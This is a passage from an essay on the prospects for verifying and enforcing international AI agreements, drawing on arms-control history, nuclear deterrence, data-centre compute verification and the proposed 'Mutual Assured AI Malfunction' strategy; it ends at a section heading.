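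Even an accurate count of drones would not show how dangerous they were. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. From a stock of 100,000 drones, 70,000 to 80,000 would then get through instead of 10,000 to 20,000. One Ukrainian company sells a suitable guidance module for $300. If a drone already has a good enough camera and computer, its owner might only need to install new software, and could do so the night before an attack.

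Inspectors had a similar problem before software mattered so much. Kristensen and colleagues point out that nearly all Russia's shorter-range nuclear launchers can also fire conventional weapons, so counting launchers does not reveal the number of nuclear warheads. The American government's estimate of those warheads has ranged from 1,000 to 2,000. An inspector allowed to open a missile could at least check whether it held a nuclear warhead, whereas opening a drone reveals very little about what its software will do.

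*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. It examines whether states could verify several kinds of agreement now or after five years of serious effort. For rules about AI-enabled weapons, the researchers rate the prospects as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years. They think states could learn to verify rules about computing in data centres in that time.

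They give technical and political reasons. To verify a rule about what a computer does, inspectors usually need access to its hardware, which is much easier to get in a data centre than in thousands of machines that move around. Armed forces also keep the details of their weapons secret, and a state that proved its drones followed the rules might reveal how to defeat them. The finding applies to detailed rules about how weapons behave. A total ban on a type of weapon might be easier to check, but only if the weapon looked different from everything states were still allowed to own.

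### Which weapons could be decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists weapons that advanced AI might make possible and sorts them by how much power they would give. Some would bring "subnuclear dominance", meaning their owner could defeat rivals in most ways but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. These include better drones, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and a cyberattack that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Others might bring a "strategic monopoly" by also removing the threat of retaliation. Examples are ways of finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, a nearly perfect missile defence, and AI-made deceptions so elaborate that a rival could not tell what was happening.

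Drones and cyberweapons are probably the easiest of these to hide, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect them to end nuclear deterrence. Ukraine's attack supports their view of drones. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, with 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. If the SBU had destroyed every bomber in Russia, almost nine-tenths of those warheads would have been unaffected. A small drone can set fire to an aircraft full of fuel, but it can do very little to a missile in a concrete silo or a submarine at sea.

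Submarines in port are more exposed than those at sea. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, warns that they could be the next targets, along with missile systems whose locations are known. Mobile launchers are also fairly easy to destroy if an attacker can find them. A much larger attack might badly weaken a nuclear force, but to destroy all of it, the attacker would still have to reach the silos and the submarines at sea.

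### The dispute over nuclear retaliation

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to stop nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons from getting through. If an attacker destroyed 99% of the 1,596 warheads on Russia's deployed missiles before launch, about 16 would survive. If missile defences stopped 90% of those, one or two would get through, and each could kill hundreds of thousands of people. If the attack destroyed only 95% of the warheads, about 80 would survive and eight would get through. The real result would be less predictable than these averages, because a single missed submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

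Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two national security researchers, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence will continue to limit even a state with far better AI. They accept that if AI did undermine deterrence, its owner could dominate everyone else. Patell and Guest are doubtful about a decisive strategic advantage, partly because so many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

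Other writers think AI could meet those conditions. pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could help a state find submarines and mobile launchers, aim its missiles more precisely and shoot down whatever the victim fired back. No single system would have to be perfect, because better defences would make up for a less complete first strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that military technology used to advance slowly enough for a threatened state to protect its nuclear weapons in time, but automated research might put one country years or decades ahead of its rivals.

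The disagreement is mostly about how quickly a state could turn a design into working equipment, and whether its rivals would notice in time to respond. Rivals might respond quite cheaply, for example by building more missiles, keeping more submarines at sea or preparing to launch sooner. Russia has already done some of this. Kristensen and colleagues say its modernisation programme is partly a response to American missile defences, which Russian leaders have long feared would one day stop their missiles.

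### What would have to be visible

Rivals can respond only to what they know about, so it matters which weapons a state could prepare without building anything conspicuous.

| Possible weapon | Could it threaten nuclear deterrence, according to Hendrycks and colleagues? | Would it need a large visible deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Yes | Yes: radars, interceptors and flight tests |
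| Finding submarines | Yes | Only if existing sensors were not good enough |
| Finding mobile launchers | Yes | Only if existing satellites were not good enough |
| AI-made deception | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | No | No |
| Mass drones | No | Storage could be hidden, but large-scale training and movement would be harder to hide |

A missile defence that could stop hundreds of warheads would be very hard to hide. It would need thousands of interceptors, and its owner would have to test them in flight, where other countries can watch. Foreign analysts follow Russia's missile tests closely enough to know that its new Sarmat missile failed repeatedly, and that a launch in May 2026 was the missile's first known success in four years.

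In 2014 the American government accused Russia of developing and testing a cruise missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, but debris found in Ukraine has since confirmed that Russia has used the missile there. The discovery of the tests partly supports Paul Nitze's argument that a state could not test hidden missiles undetected. But Russia kept the missile despite the accusation, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

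Submarine detection is the most worrying candidate, because the breakthrough might consist of software. If a better program could find submarines in data that a navy already collects, the navy would have nothing new to deploy. Its rivals would keep trusting their submarines and see no reason to protect them. The navy could then destroy the submarines with ships, aircraft and missiles it already owned for other purposes. Nobody knows whether the existing data contain enough information to find submarines this way. If they don't, the navy would have to spread new sensors across large areas of ocean, which rivals would be much more likely to notice.

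A state would also find it hard to be sure that such a system worked. It could compare the program's results with the positions of its own submarines, but a rival's submarines may sound different. It could secretly follow a few foreign submarines for months, but to attack it would have to find nearly all of them on the same day, and it could not rehearse that. Cyberweapons have the same weakness, because a full test on a rival's power grid would be an attack. The rival might also replace the vulnerable equipment without knowing that anyone planned to exploit it.

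### Turning a stockpile into a usable force

A country that stockpiles drones also needs trained people to fly them. The SBU's pilots trained for months before the attack and studied the weak points of each type of aircraft. Steckler reports that every unmanned system in the war in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot and that many need a whole crew. To launch 100,000 drones of this kind at once, a country would therefore need about 100,000 pilots, who would have to practise somewhere and could talk about it.

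Better AI would reduce this problem, since a program that has learned to fly one drone can be copied to all of them. Steckler thinks small drones are still far from that. The best object-recognition programs that run on small onboard computers do about 30% worse than the laboratory versions, and smoke, bad weather and decoys cause them to make mistakes. In January 2026 the head of a Ukrainian drone company called the state of swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another, "overstated". These limits could disappear quickly given how fast AI is improving, but the programs would still need data from realistic conditions, and satellites can see large outdoor exercises.

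Armed forces are also slow to change how they fight. The US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test, and Steckler expects autonomous weapons to be much harder to adopt because they require new tactics, units, training and supply systems. A major war would remove many of these obstacles, as the war in Ukraine has. A government preparing in secret during peacetime would lack the pressure of war, and it could not tell most of its own soldiers what they were preparing for.

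Slow adoption matters less for a small operation. The SBU did not have to reorganise Ukraine's army, and only a few people knew the full plan. A special unit with a few hundred drones could probably prepare a damaging raid in any country without attracting attention. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a government would need a much larger force, and that force would have to work the first time. Russia's army trained openly for years before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it still performed much worse than experts had expected.

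## Why states refuse monitoring that would catch cheating

Monitors can only use the methods that governments allow. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and both knew that on-site inspections would help enforce it. They could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year, so the treaty they signed did not ban underground tests.

### Three inspections or seven

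Seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away. But in the early 1960s scientists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, and settling a doubtful case would have required a visit to the site. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

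Science could not have settled whether three or seven inspections a year was the right number. If one of a hundred suspicious tremors in a year had been a secret test, inspectors who picked sites at random would have had a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. Visiting the most suspicious sites first would have improved their chances, but even seven visits would have left a lot of doubt. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Each visit would have reassured Washington a little but also given it another opportunity to spy.

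Monitoring has improved greatly since then. An international network of roughly 300 stations and laboratories, set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, can detect an explosion of about one kiloton almost anywhere on Earth, and smaller ones in many regions. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) In 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. However, a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, this weakened the signal about 70-fold, which would make a one-kiloton test look like about 14 tons of explosive.

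A cheat would also have to dig the cavity unnoticed and stop radioactive gas from leaking out. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says that opponents of a complete ban stressed the assumptions that favoured a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulties a cheat would face. As instruments have improved, the argument has shifted to smaller explosions. The 1996 treaty provides for on-site inspections, but they cannot begin until it takes effect, which requires ratification by the United States, China and several other countries that have not ratified it.

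### How much openness a state can afford

Rival states would often be better off if they all spent less on weapons, yet they seldom agree to. The usual explanation is that each fears the others would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states could remove this fear by allowing inspections, but refuse because an inspector who can see whether a base holds forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it.

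In their mathematical model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Leaving aside a small discount for future payoffs, the first state will keep its promise if

chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from the weapon − cost of trying.

The deal is worth what the two states save by not racing or fighting, because that is the most the monitoring state could offer as a reward. Finishing the weapon also counts as exposure, because the model assumes that its owner would reveal it. Monitoring therefore has to be better if the weapon would bring more power or if a cheater could finish it sooner. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra bombs matter less when a state already has a hundred.

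The monitored state needs to keep the other side from learning so much that it would rather attack or start arming than keep to the deal. Suppose that deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection each year, but inspections with more than a 40% chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack tempting. Then no level of inspection suits both sides. If inspectors could detect cheating while learning less about everything else, and the safe limit rose to 80%, any level between 60% and 80% would work.

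The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, even if the forbidden weapon were decisive and the other side slow to respond. The monitoring state would learn of a violation at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. Until then, both sides would have saved the cost of an arms race. But this assumes that the deal itself does not slow the response. A country that had closed its AI laboratories and given up its chips would start further behind than one that had never stopped, so it might reasonably refuse a deal even with perfect monitoring.

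### Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 war. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office both protected him and hid the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security, and in captured recordings he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

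This account differs from the Iraq Survey Group's, in which Saddam was vague about his weapons to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman say there is no good evidence for that explanation. But they probably go too far in claiming that if Saddam had not feared spying, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The United States invaded in March 2003 even though inspectors could by then enter any building in Iraq without notice.

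Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections because it wanted to hide its weakness. The great powers limited battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Allied inspectors had monitored Germany closely after the First World War, and even France admitted that this had worked. But the British Admiralty feared that inspectors in Britain would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, a shortage its minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

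The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can agree on monitoring that exposes fewer secrets. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology and other secrets to Soviet inspectors. In the second round of talks they asked for access to only one missile factory. They also designed a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans decided to accept that risk.

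Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This is a reason for caution about Coe and Vaynman's theory, because much of their evidence is officials saying that inspections would endanger national security, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can say the same. The change in Soviet thinking also came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power between the two rounds. Vaynman has since argued that political uncertainty, from new leaders or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

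### Telling civilian and military uses apart

How much inspectors need to see depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (*Dual Use Deception*, 2023) consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more about other weapons and industries when the technology is widely used. They sorted 24 technologies this way, some of which changed category over time, and examined what agreements states had reached about them.

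| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties, the first without inspections | Warships and aircraft: limits that states check by spying or with restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyberweapons, spacecraft since 1970, modern biotechnology: no limits except a germ-weapons ban without inspectors |

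Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they came to look less like space rockets. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, and the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite photography, but that and the clearer difference between missiles and space rockets probably both helped.

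The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the list of banned weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could reveal so much about other American equipment that the risk would be unacceptable.

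Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, but an inspector at a nuclear plant learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that they were not building a bomb, because Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

Vaynman and Volpe call it a "dead zone" for arms control when a technology has many uses that are hard to tell apart. Only five of the 24 technologies they surveyed fall into this zone, so the evidence for it is thinner than the size of the survey suggests. They also classified the technologies themselves, and had to use their judgement when a technology's features supported different classifications.

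### What inspectors would learn in an AI data centre

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian AI programs will look alike and governments will not let rivals examine their code. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they own. That would help little against a decisive capability, because its first visible misuse might already secure the advantage. Their survey leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it applies to AI chips only by analogy.

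Daley thinks that AI computing falls between missile silos and germ laboratories. A large data centre is hard to hide, but its chips may serve customers, analyse intelligence or train a forbidden model. How intrusive monitoring must be therefore depends on the rule that states choose. A limit on the number of large data centres would resemble the limits on battleships, and monitors could check much of it from outside. To check a limit on what the chips compute, monitors would have to look inside. They might then learn how quickly a country could expand its computing, where its bottlenecks were, which sites did secret government work and how its best companies trained their models.

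The parties could make checking easier by banning more. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that inspectors would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the economic cost might have been too high. Similarly, if every large AI data centre had to close, monitors would not need to know what each one was doing, but customers would lose the services that ran there.

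Better AI could make an agreement harder to reach, because it would help monitors find secrets as well as violations. Daley warns that harmless-looking records of chip use and faults might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. A rival could also store the records until it had an AI system good enough to interpret them. A government that feared this would allow less access, leaving monitors less certain. Opponents of the agreement could then cite that uncertainty to demand more access than before.

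### Checking declared work without revealing it

Engineers are now trying to do for data centres what the 1987 sensor did for missile factories. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six kinds of check. Three rely on people, namely whistleblowers, interviews and spies. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A check on a declared data centre might work as follows:

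1. The operator declares what the chips have done and keeps the code, data and results. It gives the monitors a digital fingerprint of these files, which would show whether anyone had changed them but does not reveal their contents.
2. Devices outside the chips record some of the data passing between them and the power they use. Both countries examine the devices beforehand, because the host will worry that they leak secrets and the monitors will worry that the host has tampered with them.
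3. A small computing centre that both countries trust repeats randomly chosen parts of the declared work. It tells the monitors only whether the results match the records.
4. The monitors compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done with the power they used. A large gap would suggest that the operator had left something out.

The trusted centre would have to repeat only a small part of a training run. If an operator divided the run into 10,000 pieces and falsified the records for 1% of them, repeating 300 pieces would expose at least one false record about 95% of the time. Those 300 pieces are 3% of the run, so the trusted centre would need about 3,000 similar chips to keep up with a data centre of 100,000. This calculation assumes that false records always fail the test, but a cheat might write code specifically to fool it, and Baker and colleagues list this among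 the unsolved problems. Chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the test has to tolerate small differences.

Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a company could prove that a training run had stayed below 10^24 FLOP without showing its code or data. Producing such a proof currently takes far more computing than the work it verifies, which makes it impractical for large runs. The proof also wouldn't cover other runs on the same chips, so monitors would still need the measuring devices. Daley adds that even with a proof, governments would have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

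Most of this technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade both the chip-based checks and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. States could do this by installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides had verified.

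*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) is more guarded. It says the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the US and China can find arrangements that both accept. Scientists could start testing the methods together before there is an agreement. An international group did this for the nuclear test ban, but that work took two decades.

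Even perfect versions of these checks would cover only declared chips, so they could not find a hidden data centre. They would also have to work quickly, because 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit in about three days. A monthly check might find the violation only after the operator had copied the finished model elsewhere.

### Critics who expect China to cheat

Some critics think no monitoring equipment could make an AI agreement with China worthwhile. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants an agreement because it "intends to cheat" and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They say American law would force American companies to obey, while the Communist Party could ignore the rules at home. They would rather the United States kept China from getting advanced chips and the machines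 that make them.

Dodge and Hochberg also call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, partly because the same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. (According to a note at the end of the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that makes this argument.) This is a good objection to rules about how people use AI models, but a weaker one to limits on training, which takes thousands of chips. Their own plan also depends on keeping track of chips, and they admit that current export controls leak.

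The main historical example is Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles. The other powers knew about it and did too little, so better monitoring would not have helped. The example casts doubt on whether governments will act on what monitors tell them.

MIRI argues that if governments believed superintelligence could kill everyone, they would allow inspections that they would refuse for a smaller benefit. The same belief would reduce the temptation to cheat, since in Coe and Vaynman's model nobody gains from a weapon that destroys its owner. But a government that thought it could control superintelligence would still be tempted, so both sides would have to believe in the danger and each be confident that the other did.

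Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as evidence that a great danger can bring rivals to cooperate quickly. The superpowers did set up a direct communications link and ban most kinds of nuclear test in 1963. But only a few months after coming close to nuclear war, they could not agree on whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. A threat of extinction might frighten governments more than the missile crisis did, but probably only if they had an equally vivid reason to believe in it.

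### Why the leader may not want to give warning

Monitoring would warn rivals that a country was close to a decisive advantage and give them time to respond, so a country that expects to win the race has another reason to refuse it. Daley thinks that two rivals could agree to warn each other of large training runs if both expected development to continue and neither thought a small lead would last. If a lead could become permanent, the country behind would most need the warning, but agreement would be hardest to reach because the leader would not want to give it.

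A leading state might still accept monitoring if it was unsure of staying ahead. Governments often do not know how far ahead they are, since their rivals keep secrets too. The leading state might also worry that a frightened rival would attack before the lead became decisive, much as West Germany worried about the Soviet Union. But both reasons weaken as the leading state becomes more confident.

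In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). This is consistent with Daley's argument, because a leading state can hold talks without letting anyone into its data centres.

### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

The talks began with a danger on which the two countries' interests largely align. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Bessent said after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May that the two governments would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry described the outcome more loosely, as an agreement to hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*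 (2026).

When Xi visited Washington in September, he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American side calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese side calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

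In November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement would also be very hard to verify, like other rules about what a weapon's software does.

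None of these announcements limits the training of AI systems or lets either country inspect the other's data centres.

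## What the other side can do when it suspects cheating

In January 1961, while governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in "After Detection—What?", an article in *Foreign Affairs*, that even a high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Opponents of arms control sometimes quote the title's question as if it had no answer, but Iklé later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

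### What a cheat has to fear

Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation study, examined four possible consequences for a state caught cheating. World opinion might turn against it, or the injured country might respond politically. The injured country might also build whatever it would have built without the agreement, or go further.

According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". He thought sanctions would worry cautious cheats more than reckless ones, and that the injured government might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. Rebuilding to the old balance would not deter much either, because a cheat would lose nothing by trying, a view Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted the injured country to spend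 more on defence and accept a harder arms race, so that the cheat would be worse off than if it had complied.

No such threat would worry a state that already had a decisive advantage, so the others would have to act before it gained one, when their evidence would probably still be weak.

Governments are often slow to act even on good evidence. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. The radar is one of four cases of cheating examined in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control. In a more recent essay, the institute (2026) argues that Washington avoids confronting cheats because it wants to keep agreements alive.

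A state that detects cheating may also choose to keep quiet about it. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of declassified American records, found that US leaders sometimes concealed nuclear violations they had detected when they thought a programme was too advanced to reverse and that news of it would encourage other countries to cheat. Otherwise they shared what they knew, partly to organise punishment. A violator therefore has a reason to get as far as possible before anyone notices.

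Even a government that wants to act may struggle to find partners. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's. A technology that threatened everyone should attract more enforcers, but they would still have to believe the evidence. Many American allies had learned to doubt such evidence after the United States failed to prove its "yellow rain" allegations, or that a Sudanese drug factory it bombed in 1998 was making weapons. Roberts adds that governments that would rather not act find it convenient to argue about the evidence.

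### Why rivals cannot simply promise restraint

A state close to getting a powerful new weapon could promise never to use it against its rivals, so that both sides avoid a war. James Fearon explained in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* that such a bargain can fail even when both sides know all the facts, because nothing forces the state to keep its promise once it has the weapon. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

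Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100, and a war would do each of them damage worth 10. Country A has a 50% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 40 to it. Once country B has its new weapon, A's chance will fall to 10%. B could then expect 80 from a war and would not settle for less. That would leave A with at most 20, so A does better by fighting now. B would gladly promise A 45 to prevent this, but A knows that B would later have no reason to keep the promise.

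Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Bargaining breaks down if power shifts so far and so fast that the declining side would lose more than both sides together would save by avoiding a war. In the example, A loses 40 from the shift, and a war wastes only 20. If the weapon reduced A's chance of winning only to 40%, A would lose 10, and the two countries could still reach a deal. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, because its owner could take everything and lose little.

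B could avoid the problem by not building the weapon, provided A could see that it wasn't. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modeled this situation in their 2014 article *Known Unknowns*. In their model, if a state's military preparations are fully visible, the threat of a preventive war deters it from starting them, and peace holds. If it can prepare in secret, it may hope to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this, so it may attack without firm evidence.

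Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. A state needs less evidence to justify a strike that is more likely to work. The threat of such a strike also deters more states from arming, so a larger share of suspects are innocent. Their main historical example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

### When a strike on suspicion looks rational

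Suppose a government rates being dominated by a rival as a loss of 100. A strike on the rival would cost it 10, whether or not the rival was guilty, and would have an 80% chance of stopping a real programme. The government thinks there is a probability *q* that the rival is building the weapon, and it expects no further warning. Its expected losses are

waiting: 100 × *q*

striking: 10 + 20 × *q*

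Striking looks better once *q* is above 12.5%. If governments struck whenever they were 12.5% sure, and their estimates were accurate, seven out of eight strikes would hit a country that was not building the weapon.

Better monitoring gives the government a reason to wait, because it may get proof of cheating while it still has time to strike. The table shows how sure the government would have to be before an immediate strike looked better than waiting.

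| Cost of a strike | No further warning | 75% chance of proof in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% | 36% |
| 40 | 50% | 80% |

A strike on a nuclear-armed rival belongs in the lower row or beyond it, where the loss from striking is 80 or more and a strike would never look better than waiting. But these conclusions depend on how bad the government thinks domination would be. If it rated the loss from domination at 1,000 instead of 100, and the loss from a strike was still 10, it would attack when it was just over 1% sure, and almost any serious rival could arouse that much suspicion.

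### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to turn this temptation to attack into a source of stability. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain control of superintelligence, and they want everyone to know it in advance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It would work roughly as follows:

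1. Each power watches its rivals' AI projects, through spying at first and later perhaps through agreed inspections.
2. If a project becomes threatening, the others begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run.
3. If the project continues, they move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.
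4. Since every power expects this response, none of them makes a bid for dominance.

The plan also includes building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and continuing talks about what each side would not tolerate. MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the strikes of June 2025 left inspectors unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium.

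In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney considers the case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's rough guesses, but a plan that depends on three fairly likely steps can still be unlikely to work.

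### Seeing the bid in time

MAIM cannot stop a project that rivals notice too late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons rivals could notice too late, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied to most of them a month later.

Chips and data centres are fairly easy to monitor, but they are poor indicators of progress. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because it had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Conversely, if China bought many chips for an ordinary national cloud service, American intelligence agencies could overestimate its progress. An attack on those chips might then start a war even though China had not cheated.

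Hendrycks and Khoja would watch for what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design the next generation without human help. This is a clearer danger sign than a chip purchase, but companies are approaching it gradually, as AI takes on a growing share of their research. A rival would have to decide what share justified an attack, and a developer could advance in steps too small to provoke one.

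Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but everyone would notice a cyberattack that destroyed a power grid, whereas a company could hand its research over to AI without anyone outside knowing.

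Progress might also be too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think is long enough. That may be too short if rivals miss the beginning. If the process took six months and they noticed it after four, they would have two months to agree on what they had seen, try mild sabotage, see whether it had worked and prepare something stronger.

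The search is harder because at least a dozen laboratories in the United States work on advanced AI, some at several sites, and spies would have to follow all of them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily. This is a good answer for a project leading an unrestricted race, but if an agreement had stopped everyone else, a violator might get ahead with far fewer chips.

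Spying can itself provoke a rival. To learn how close a project is to success, a spy may need to see the same algorithms that would help the spy's own country catch up. The target cannot know whether the spy means to monitor the project or copy it, so it has reason to tighten security and spread false reports that it is behind. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects whatever anyone decides. They also count the poor security at most AI companies as an advantage, because it lets rivals see what is going on. But poor security also makes models easier to steal, and a government that expects such theft may soon tighten security.

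MAIM's defenders reply more broadly that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that without an agreed series of steps, frightened governments might go straight to war. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove these dangers. But the steps help only after a government has noticed something, and do not make a hidden project easier to find. Each side may also still want to attack first if it expects to be attacked.

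### How much sabotage can achieve

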